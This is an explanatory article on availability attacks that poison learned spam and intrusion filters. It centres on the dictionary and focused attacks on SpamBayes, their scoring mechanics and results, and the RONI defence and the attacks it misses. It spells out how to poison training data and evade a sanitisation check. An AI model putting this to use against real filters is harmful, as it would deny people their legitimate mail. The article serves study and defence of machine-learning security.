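# Availability attacks that make learned filters unusable

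## Learned filters and what it means to make one unusable

A learned filter is a program that learns from examples which messages, network traffic or requests to block and which to let through. Spam filters are the most familiar kind; others detect network intrusions or viruses. The threats keep changing, so operators retrain their filters on recent data, some of which comes from strangers, including the people the filter is meant to stop. An availability attack uses this training data, or the inputs the filter has to classify, to cause so many errors that the filter becomes unusable. Most of these errors are false positives, legitimate items that the filter blocks or flags. A harmful item that the filter lets through is a false negative.

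Much of the vocabulary for such attacks comes from a group of computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. In an early paper from the group, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make a learning system perform so badly that administrators would have to turn off their intrusion detector.

### Why operators retrain, and who supplies the data

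Engineers used to build intrusion detectors by writing down rules for normal and hostile behavior, and such rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. A learning program works out the rule itself. It receives a set of examples, each consisting of an item x and a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for legitimate), and searches a family F of candidate rules for the one that makes the smallest total error on them:

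f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ, the loss, measures how wrong the rule's answer is on one example. A small total loss on old examples is useful only if future items resemble them, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. Mail and network traffic change over time, so a rule that fitted well in January may fit badly by June. The usual remedy is to retrain it.

The classic experiments assume weekly retraining. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who attacked the open-source spam filter SpamBayes in 2008, assumed an organization that trains one filter on everybody's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for instance every week. SpamBayes labels each message as ham (legitimate mail), spam, or unsure if it cannot decide. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, likewise assumed that the operator of a detector of abnormal traffic on a backbone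 network retrains it at the start of each week on the previous week's traffic.

An outsider can add messages to the training set by sending the victim mail, without breaking into any system. Nelson and colleagues considered several ways a victim might assemble the set. If the victim retrains on all mail, everything the attacker sends goes in. If the victim labels messages by hand, the attacker's mail goes in correctly labeled as spam. Careful labeling does not prevent the attack, because the damage comes from the words that the filter learns to associate with the correct label. If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter also gets wrong, which is harder but may be possible.

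The same experimenters let the attacker write any message body but not the headers, and they labeled every attack message as spam in training. They considered the labeling rule a handicap for the attacker, since attack mail labeled as ham could help later spam reach the inbox. The rule is also realistic for a personal filter, whose users have no reason to sabotage it. Huang and colleagues thought it much easier to trick people into marking an odd but legitimate message as spam than into marking spam as legitimate. They noted that web-based mail is different, because many of its users may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose.

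A traffic detector of the kind the Berkeley group studied needs no labels. It builds a model of normal traffic from what crossed the network during the training week, excluding intervals that the current detector has already flagged, and later raises an alarm when traffic departs from the model. Anyone who can send packets through the network contributes to the model. A spammer adds whole examples to the training set and controls nearly everything in them, so the natural measure of effort is the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the training set. For example, 100 messages among 10,000 make a poisoning rate of 1%. The traffic detector's training examples are time intervals that other people's traffic already fills. The attacker can only add traffic to them, within the capacity of the links, so the measure of effort is how much traffic he adds.

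The same channel exists outside mail and backbone networks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) notes that attackers seldom have access to an existing training database but can often supply new data, for example through honeypots, decoy machines that collect malicious software for study. Neural networks that monitor industrial plants may also keep training while they run, which is the setting of *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*. Continuous learning also gives an attacker time, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that a gradual attack on a filter that learns this way may be hard to detect.

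The Berkeley papers generally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. SpamBayes's source code was public in any case. The papers assume less knowledge of the data, and a spammer may know only what language the victim's mail is in.

### Why false positives do the damage

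Most of a filter's input is harmless, so even a modest false positive rate produces many false positives. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used traffic measurements averaged over five-minute intervals, which gives 2,016 measurements a week. A detector that classified each interval and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones would raise about 100 false alarms a week, or one every hour and forty minutes.

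Suppose that three real attacks occur in that week and the detector catches all of them. The operator gets about 104 alarms, of which fewer than 3 in 100 are genuine. Checking them takes 26 hours, at 15 minutes each. Missing one of the three attacks would be a serious failure, but the other two alarms would still be useful. A hundred false alarms make even the true ones little use, because the operator can't tell which are true without doing the work that the detector was supposed to save.

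The arithmetic for mail is similar. A user might receive 300 legitimate messages and 700 spam messages in a week (invented but plausible figures). If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate mail, it hides three messages, and an occasional glance through the spam folder is enough to find them. If it blocks 30%, the user has to look through nearly 800 messages to find the 90 legitimate ones, so the filter no longer spares them from sorting through spam.

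SpamBayes can label a message unsure, as well as spam or ham (legitimate mail), which complicates counting its errors. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Either way somebody has to read them, so a filter that called everything unsure would save its user no time. Nelson and colleagues therefore treated ham labeled unsure as nearly as bad as ham labeled spam. "Misclassified ham" can include both, which matters when comparing results.

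### What the attacker gets out of it

The victim may turn the filter off. This helps a spammer, because all later spam then arrives without needing a disguise. Even a victim who keeps the filter, but has to search the spam folder for missing mail, sees more advertisements than before.

In the other outcome, the filter stays on and removes legitimate items. The attacker may have no interest in spam. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that bids for a contract and wants to keep its competitors' bids from reaching the customer. In Huang and colleagues' version, a business owner stops a rival from receiving orders by e-mail.

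These two aims conflict, because a flood of errors gets a filter switched off, whereas an attacker who wants particular messages to vanish needs the victim to keep trusting it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observed in *The security of machine learning* that users who notice the failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that the risks can be greater still if they do not notice. However, the Berkeley experiments measured errors and did not test how actual users respond. That users would disable the filter is a plausible inference about what a sensible person would do.

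### The Berkeley classification

Between 2006 and 2011 the group classified attacks on learning systems by their influence on training, the kind of violation they cause, and their specificity. A causative attack, which most later writers call poisoning, influences training, while an exploratory attack works only through the inputs to a finished filter. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter, while an availability attack interferes with the filter's normal operation. A targeted attack concerns one item or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. Barreno and colleagues described each of these distinctions, specificity above all, as a spectrum that they divided in two for convenience.

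Two answers to each question give eight classes. The examples that Barreno and colleagues offered in 2010 all concern a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Train the filter to accept any one of several spam messages | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
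| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Disguise whichever spam message will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

In a flood, the attacker sends out a large spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim receives the bounced messages, vacation notices and angry replies. These are not spam, so the filter can classify every one correctly and the victim still cannot find the mail that matters. Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. They sketched two possibilities. An attacker could forge intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, so that the defending system blocks that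 machine, or send mail full of images to a filter that analyzes pictures slowly, so that the backlog delays ordinary messages.

The classification also determines what each side stands to lose. The group modeled an attack as a game in which the defender picks a learning procedure, the attacker then picks a way of corrupting the training data, the test data or both, and the resulting filter classifies new items. Each error causes the defender a loss. Losses are high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. The high losses are concentrated on a few items if the attack is targeted and spread widely if it is indiscriminate.

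The earliest definition did not match each kind of attack to one kind of error. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable, and they called it a broader class than the integrity attack. By 2008 the definition had narrowed, and both Barreno's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and the SpamBayes paper described availability attacks as aimed at false positives. The 2010 article used the phrase "denial of service, usually via false positives", which allows for other kinds of error. Huang and colleagues then included both versions in one section. Their list of categories repeats the 2006 wording, but the explanation below it mentions only benign items that the filter wrongly blocks.

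Attacks that produce mainly false positives are classified the same way under either definition. One example is the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a causative, indiscriminate availability attack in which the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

The choice of definition matters for the chaff attack, in which extra traffic during the training week teaches a network detector to overlook a later flood. The Berkeley group classes it as an integrity attack because the attacker wants false negatives. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a textbook chapter on the attack, keeps that label. The label fits the attacker's purpose, since he wants the detector to stay running and trusted while his flood goes by. Yet in one of Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, three weeks of slowly growing chaff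 gave the attacker an even chance of escaping detection. A detector that misses half the floods on the link it should be guarding is close to useless there, even if the operator still trusts it. If the test is whether the system is still usable, as in the 2006 definition, a severe enough chaff attack comes close to being an availability attack as well, though it lacks the false positives that the definition also mentions. Rubinstein and colleagues left for future work the version of the attack that would increase this detector's false alarms.

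## How dictionary words disable a spam filter

In April 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that about a hundred messages full of ordinary words could make SpamBayes misclassify more than a third of a victim's legitimate mail. SpamBayes suited the experiment because it relies on learning alone. SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, combines a similar learner with hand-written rules, which would probably reduce the effect. Nelson (2010) noted in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that BogoFilter and the Thunderbird mail program use the same learning method as SpamBayes. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be limited to SpamBayes, although it is the only filter the group attacked.

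### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens. Most are words, but parts of web addresses count too, and so do pieces of the header, the block of sender and routing information above the text. The filter records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. During training it counts the spam messages that contain token w, N_S(w), and the ham messages that contain it, N_H(w). If the training set has N_S spam and N_H ham messages in all, the raw token score is

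P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

The formula compares how common a word is in spam with how common it is in ham. A score near 1 indicates spam, a score near 0 indicates ham, and 0.5 favors neither. *SpamBayes update* (Udell, 2003) printed part of a list from a working filter. The word "there" appeared in 1,865 ham and 1,027 spam messages and scored 0.36, while the fragment "jon-" appeared in 38 ham messages and one spam message and scored 0.03.

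Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has occurred in a single spam message and nowhere else would get a score of 1, as if it were certain proof of spam. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score toward a starting guess x, to which it gives the weight s:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word. With the default values Nelson gives, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word from the single spam message scores 0.75. Smoothing also keeps any word from scoring exactly 0. The filter later multiplies token scores together, so without smoothing a spammer could make the whole product 0 by including one word that had occurred only in ham.

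To classify a new message, SpamBayes looks up the scores of its tokens and discards those between 0.4 and 0.6. Of the rest it keeps at most 150, the ones furthest from 0.5. Words that are absent from the message have no influence. The filter then combines the remaining scores by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests. If n numbers between 0 and 1 are purely random, minus twice the sum of their logarithms follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. SpamBayes treats the token scores as if they were such numbers and computes how unusual their product is. With F for the cumulative chi-square distribution, and the letters as in Nelson's dissertation:

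S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

Many low token scores bring S close to 0, and many high ones bring H close to 0. The message score I is therefore near 0 for a message full of ham words and near 1 for one full of spam words. If a message contains strong evidence of both ham and spam, S and H are both near 0 and I is near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between, but users can change both thresholds.

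### What 101 attack messages change

The attacker still writes only the bodies of his messages, and the victim trains on all of them as spam. This labeling rule limits the attacker considerably. In his dissertation, Nelson dropped the rule and let the victim train on disguised attack messages as ham. Poisoning 1% of the training data was then enough to get more than 80% of the attacker's later spam classified as ham or unsure.

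Suppose that the victim's filter has learned from 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and that the attacker adds 101 messages, each containing the same long list of words. The poisoning rate is 1%. The scores of four words on the list change as follows:

| Earlier messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
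| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2,500 ham, 2,000 spam | 0.444 | 0.452 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

The score of the common word in the last row hardly changes, because 101 more spam messages make little difference to 2,000. It stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the filter ignores the word before and after the attack. The word in the third row goes from appearing in 5 spam messages to appearing in 106, and changes from a good sign of ham to a moderate sign of spam. A word that was new to the filter becomes a nearly conclusive sign of spam.

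The effect on a whole message is larger than one would expect from these scores. Suppose a legitimate message has ten tokens that count toward its score, all words like the one in the third row. Before the attack it scores below 0.001, which is clearly ham. After the attack it scores 0.84, and SpamBayes labels it unsure. If it also contains one word from the attacker's list that was absent from the training mail before the attack, it scores 0.97 and goes to the spam folder.

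Most of the attack's effect thus comes from rare words, but as Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2011, the words whose scores move most are also the least likely to occur in the victim's next message. The attacker makes up for this by using many words. Most messages of some length contain a few uncommon words, and a list of 90,000 will include many of them. The header helps the victim, since a known correspondent's address is a strong sign of ham and the attacker cannot put it in his messages.

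Words that are not on the attacker's list become slightly less indicative of spam, because the total number of spam messages has grown while the number containing those words has not. For example, the score of an omitted word that appeared in 50 ham and 5 spam messages falls from 0.091 to 0.089. Graham-Cumming (2006) had tried to exploit this side effect on a similar filter in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* He sent it spam messages that each contained only a random eight-letter string in the body, hoping to lower the scores of all real spam words until spam got through. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 out of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognizing ham. Raising the scores of ham words directly takes far fewer messages.

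### Why a whole dictionary is the best choice

The attacker does not know which words the next legitimate message will contain. Nelson and colleagues represented what he does know as a set of probabilities p, one for each word, and assumed that he wants to choose the attack message a that gives the next legitimate message m the highest expected score:

max over a of E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

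I_a is the message score after the filter has trained on a. There are far too many possible word lists to compare, but two properties of SpamBayes simplify the problem. First, a word's score depends only on how many messages contain that word and on the totals, so adding "lantern" to the attack messages does not change the score of "invoice". Second, raising the score of any word in a message never lowers the message score. Adding a word to the attack therefore never hurts the attacker, and it helps him if the word appears in the victim's mail.

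An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail has to treat all words as equally likely, so the best attack is to send every possible word. Nobody can write such a message, because the possible tokens include every misspelling, name and number. The dictionary attack instead sends a dictionary of the victim's language. An attacker who knows exactly which words a future message will contain can achieve the same effect on that message by sending only those words. Most attackers would know something in between, perhaps the jargon of the victim's trade. The paper left finding the best word list of limited length to future work.

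In his dissertation, Nelson found exceptions to both steps of the argument. The second step, that raising a token's score never lowers the message's score, fails in some cases because SpamBayes discards token scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a message has two tokens that count, one scoring 0.02 and the other 0.39. The message scores 0.07, because the second token is weaker evidence of legitimacy than the first. If the attack raises 0.39 to 0.45, the filter drops that token and the message score falls to 0.02, which makes the message look more legitimate. This cannot happen if the message has more than 150 tokens outside the discarded range.

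The other exception is that including a word in the attack, which normally gives it a higher score than omitting it would, can instead give it a lower one. This can happen when spam vastly outnumbers ham, because the raw score formula treats the two as equally common. With the default settings and k attack messages, the training set would need more than 4 + 3k times as many spam messages, including the attack, as ham messages. That threshold is 7 for one attack message and 307 for 101, and none of the experiments came near it. Strictly speaking, the dictionary attack is therefore optimal only against a simplified SpamBayes that uses every token. Finding the best list against the real filter would require knowing the victim's future messages.

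### What the experiment measured

The Berkeley group tested the attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a collection of 92,189 messages built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They drew an inbox of 10,000 messages from it, half of them spam, and measured SpamBayes's errors with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine parts plus the attack messages, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 10%.

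The researchers compared several word lists, including the Aspell spell checker's dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an older system of online discussion groups. The dissertation added a shorter Usenet list of 25,000 words. For the "optimal" attack, the researchers simulated messages containing every possible token, which gives an upper limit that no real sender could reach. The table shows the results at 1% poisoning as reported in the dissertation. The last column is calculated from the group's published token ratios.

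| Word list | Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified | Attack's share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspell | 98,568 | 18% | about 78% |
| Usenet, short | 25,000 | 19% | about 47% |
| Usenet, long | 90,000 | 37% | about 76% |
| Optimal | every possible token | 96% | – |

The 2008 paper gives 36% for the long Usenet list. Usenet words work better because Usenet posts, like email, contain slang and common misspellings that a spelling dictionary leaves out. About 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words occur in the TREC corpus, compared with about 16,100 of the words in the longer Aspell list. Even the short Usenet list, with a quarter as many words as Aspell, slightly outperformed it.

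The 36% figure almost certainly includes ham that SpamBayes labeled unsure. The paper plots two curves for each word list, one for ham labeled spam and one for ham labeled spam or unsure, and its text does not specify which curve the 36% comes from. The dissertation, however, calls these figures overall misclassification rates. It also lists the labels separately for a smaller test, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and again 1% poisoning. In that test, the optimal attack made SpamBayes label 83% of ham as spam and 12% as unsure. Only the sum, 95%, is close to the 96% in the table.

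That smaller test better shows what a user would experience. Without an attack, SpamBayes labeled 2.5% of ham unsure and practically none of it spam. After the Aspell attack, it labeled 12% of ham spam and 23% unsure. A Usenet word list raised those figures to 24% and 29%. A user would therefore have lost about a quarter of their legitimate mail to the spam folder if their mail program left unsure messages in the inbox, and would have had to look for more than half of it outside the inbox if the program filed them separately. The totals are higher than in the large inbox, perhaps because a filter trained on fewer examples has seen fewer words often enough to keep their scores stable.

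In the same test, the share of spam that the filter labeled correctly rose from 80% to at least 98% after the poisoning, because the attack raises the scores of words in all kinds of mail. A user who judged the filter by how little spam reached the inbox would have thought it had improved.

The low poisoning rate understates how much text the attacker has to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that with 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the long Usenet list contributes about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell list 7 times as many. These ratios imply that the average message in the inbox had fewer than 300 tokens and that an attack message was more than 300 times as long. Even at 1% of messages, the attacker supplied about three-quarters of the text. They argued that administrators are more likely to notice the number of messages than the number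 of tokens. That may have been true, but messages 300 times the normal length are easy to find once somebody looks for them.

### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who wants to block a particular message can use a much shorter word list. In this focused attack, he sends spam containing words he expects in that message. To suppress a competitor's bid, for example, he might include the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The attack messages are about as long as ordinary mail, and the filter still handles other messages largely as before, so the victim has less reason to suspect it. Security practitioners already knew that an adaptive defense could be used to harm a third party. Burge (2004) wrote in *Is predictable spam filtering a vulnerability?* that intrusion prevention systems had always been vulnerable to forged intrusions, which get an innocent machine blocked.

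For the 2008 paper, the group picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each token of a target with a fixed probability. When that probability was 30%, 300 attack messages changed the label of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong.) When the probability was 50%, SpamBayes misclassified 32% of the targets after 100 attack messages.

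Nelson repeated the experiment in his dissertation with an inbox of 10,000 messages. This time the attacker knew a fixed share of each target's tokens, and he left out targets with 100 tokens or fewer. The attack did much better, changing the label of more than 90% of the targets when the attacker knew half of each target's tokens and used 101 attack messages.

A changed label is often not enough for this attacker, however. He wants the message to go unread, and people do look at mail marked unsure. Nelson's test with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and 1% poisoning separates the two outcomes, over 35 attacks:

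| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labeled spam | Labeled unsure | Still labeled ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| 90% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 100% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

When the attacker knew 30% of the tokens in a target message, the attack changed the label of 70% of the targets but sent only 5% to the spam folder. To reliably send a message there, the attacker needs to know most of its text. That is hard for a personal letter but easier for a bid or an invoice that follows a standard template.

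### What filter developers made of it

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, brought the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list the month it appeared. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) thought the attack very similar to one he had helped publish four years earlier, which he had not seen spammers use since. For that earlier attack, described in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. According to Graham-Cumming's summary, the share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. Slides from September 2004 (SpamAssassin, 2004) presented the attack as effective if users train on the padded spam.

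Filter developers therefore knew about the principle well before 2008. The Berkeley paper added the argument for using a whole dictionary, the focused attack, and measurements at low poisoning rates. It also weakened one of the defenses that Stern and colleagues had proposed, which was to give little weight to common words because an attacker can easily guess that the victim uses them. An attacker who sends the whole dictionary does not have to guess, and most of the damage comes from uncommon words.

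Mason wondered how large the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message. Nelson considered a similar limit in his dissertation. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the TREC corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, although the corpus lacks many of the original attachments. Nelson objected that the attacker could split the dictionary over more messages, which is true, but the attack would then need many more of them. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the long Usenet list needs 18 messages instead of one, and repeating every word 101 times takes about 1,800 messages, or 15% of the training set. The attacker could reduce this number somewhat by repeating the rarest words less often, since five appearances in spam are enough to give a new word a score of 0.92. Even so, a simple limit would have made the result much less striking.

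Mason also thought the paper's proposal to test each message's effect before training on it was worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like this by intuition when he had to train a filter by hand.

The SpamBayes developers had already discussed inserted words in connection with a 2004 study in which Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding as few as 50 common words. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, was puzzled by the result, because common words should mostly score between 0.4 and 0.6 and so have no effect. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, expected that such words would soon become neutral or even indicative of spam once users trained on enough padded messages. He was describing how the filter would recover from Wittel and Wu's attack, but the dictionary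 attack works by the same mechanism. The change in scores is harmless for words as common as the one in the last row of the first table, but it creates false positives when the words are rarer.

Pitt also complained that the test messages had almost no headers, and Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the filter was apparently trained on every message. The first complaint applies less to the Berkeley experiment, where only the dictionary messages had empty headers, and in the dissertation even those carried headers taken from real spam. The second applies fully, because the filter was trained on every message there too. Training only on the filter's mistakes would not necessarily protect users, though. A message that contains a whole dictionary includes some of the strongest ham words as well as some of the strongest spam words, so SpamBayes tends to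 score it near 0.5 and classify it as unsure. Users who train only on mistakes also label the unsure messages by hand and train on them.

### Evidence from real mail

Spam padded with innocent text was common. In May 2004 a SpamBayes user complained that since February more and more spammers had been adding short stories or lists of innocent words, and that the filter now rated over half of his spam as suspect at most. Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, answered that he received plenty of spam without this trouble, and advised training on the mistakes while keeping ham and spam in balance. Another user, in *More on 'Spammer Attempts to Circumvent*, found that long narratives were the second most common kind of message in his unsure folder, based on a sample of 34,678. These spammers were presumably trying to get advertisements through. Anyone who trained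 the filter on their mail as spam also trained it on the innocent words, but neither user reported losing legitimate mail as a result.

The best candidates for deliberate poisoning are four messages in Nelson's dissertation that people he knew had received between 2006 and 2010. They consist of strings of unrelated words, such as "asphyxiate", "bladderwort" and "crankcase", and advertise nothing. A spammer who only wanted to evade the filter would have included an advertisement, so Nelson took the messages as strong evidence that somebody was attacking his colleagues' filter. But a faulty mailing program that left out the advertisement could have produced the same messages. Nelson added that nobody had observed such mail in the quantities needed to poison a large commercial service such as Gmail or Hotmail. A year after the dissertation, Huang and colleagues, including Nelson, wrote that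 most known attacks by real spammers were attempts to evade filters.

Spammers may have had little reason to bother. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who took part in SpamBayes's early discussions, predicted in *To think like a spammer* (2002) that spammers would start worrying about filters only when their return rates fell. Even then, a spammer who disables an organization's filter does all the work of the attack, while every other spammer's mail gets through as well. The sender of a focused attack keeps the benefit to himself, but a researcher would be unlikely to notice a few dozen odd messages to one office.

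## Testing each message before training, and moving the thresholds

In the test that Mason thought worth implementing, the operator trains two small filters before adding a message to the training set, one with the message and one without it, and compares their mistakes on other mail. If the message makes the filter clearly worse, the operator leaves it out. Nelson and colleagues proposed this defense, which they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in the same 2008 paper as the dictionary attack. They also proposed a defense that needs less computation, which trains on every message and instead moves the two thresholds that separate ham, unsure and spam.

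### How RONI tests a message

The 2008 version puts a candidate message Q through the following steps:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a small training set T, and another 50 as a validation set V. About half of each set is spam.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Let both filters label the messages in V, and count how many fewer ham messages the second one labels as ham.
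4. Do this five times with new draws, and average the results.
5. Reject Q if the average loss exceeds a cut-off.

A ham message counts as lost if the second filter labels it either spam or unsure. The test does not directly use the length or wording of Q, so it can catch any message whose harm shows up in V.

The group tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. V contained about 25 ham messages. Every attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. Any cut-off between those two numbers catches all the attack messages and rejects none of the ordinary ones.

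Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. The cut-off was based on a gap in the same messages it was then used to separate. Zero false rejections among 120 messages is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 2.5%. All the candidate messages were spam, so the experiment could not show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

### Why one message does so much harm in a small set

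A single dictionary message among 10,000 others would have almost no effect. For example, if a word appears in 50 of 5,000 ham messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, one attack message containing it raises the word's smoothed score from 0.098 to 0.114.

The same word is absent from about nine in ten sets of ten ham and ten spam messages. When it is absent, the small filter ignores it, but training on one dictionary message gives the word a score of 0.75. The same happens to most of the less common words in the validation mail. A message with ten such words and nothing to offset them scores 0.94, above SpamBayes's threshold for spam.

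An ordinary spam message has the same effect on the few hundred words it contains, which helps explain how a harmless candidate could reduce the number of correctly classified ham messages by 4.4 out of 25. A dictionary message contains far more of the words in other people's mail.

The small training set thus magnifies the effect of each message. RONI needs this because the damage in a real mailbox comes from about a hundred attack messages together, and testing each one against the whole mailbox would reveal hardly any harm. But a small set also magnifies the accidental effects of ordinary messages. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) groups RONI with methods that leave out one example and measure what changes. It criticizes RONI for needing many trials and having no rule for choosing the subsets, although that choice affects how many harmful examples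 such a method finds and how many harmless ones it flags.

### A larger test

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues reported a test with inboxes of about 1,000 messages. They enlarged both the small training sets and the validation sets to 100 messages, drew three pairs of sets for each trial, and ran five trials per inbox. They also derived the cut-off from the mail by setting aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages, measuring the effect of each on the filter, and placing the cut-off three standard deviations below the median. RONI now rejected a candidate message if training on it reduced the number of correct decisions on either ham or spam by too much.

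RONI again rejected every dictionary message, including those of the simulated attack with every possible token. Each lay more than five standard deviations from the median. After the rejections, SpamBayes labeled 95% of ham correctly whichever word list the attacker had used. Without RONI, it correctly labeled 66% for the Aspell list, 47% for the Usenet list and under 5% for the attack with every token.

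In the larger test, RONI also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam when nobody was attacking. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a bell curve, a cut-off at three standard deviations would reject fewer than 3 in 1,000, so a few ordinary messages must do unusual harm. When trained without the rejected messages, the filter caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, but the share of ham that it labeled spam or unsure rose from 2.5% to 4.9%. For somebody who gets 300 legitimate messages a week, that means about seven more outside the inbox, if unsure mail goes to a separate folder. This happens every week, even without an attack, and few people have reported seeing the attack that RONI protects against.

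### The attack that RONI misses

A focused attack, which aims to block one expected message, does its damage to mail that has not arrived yet. The validation messages may have little in common with the target, so they show little or no harm. In the first test Nelson and colleagues could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary mail. In the 2010 test RONI rejected 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's tokens, and 25% when he had guessed all of them. The table shows what happened to the target messages, again at 1% poisoning:

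| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labeled ham, without RONI | Labeled ham, with RONI | Labeled spam, without RONI | Labeled spam, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the target still sent two-thirds of the targets to the spam folder. RONI rescued 21% of the targets and rejected 25% of the attack messages. These percentages are probably close because an attacker who knows every token puts the same words in all his messages, so RONI tends to reject either all of them or none.

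A defender could instead test each candidate against the message that needs protecting. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a way to do this, called targeted RONI or tRONI, which draws small training sets that classify one chosen item correctly and rejects any candidate whose addition too often changes the result. This only works if the defender knows the target, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. Mail users sometimes know it; for example, a company that has invited bids knows roughly what they will look like and could put last year's bids in the validation set. The Berkeley group drew its validation messages at random and did not try this.

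### Trusted mail and computing time

RONI tests new mail against old mail, so the old mail has to be clean. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) objects that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on it alone. The second objection is weaker for a spam filter, which has to keep learning from new mail. The first is serious because half of the trusted set must be spam, and spam comes from strangers. Checking the labels by hand would not remove the dictionary messages, because they are correctly labeled as spam.

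If 1% of the existing mail already consists of dictionary messages when the operator installs RONI, a random set of 20 messages contains at least one about 18% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. When a set does contain one, the small filter trained on it has suffered most of the damage before the candidate is added. Another dictionary message raises the score of an otherwise unknown word only from 0.75 to 0.83, so the candidate looks less harmful than it is and RONI is more likely to accept it.

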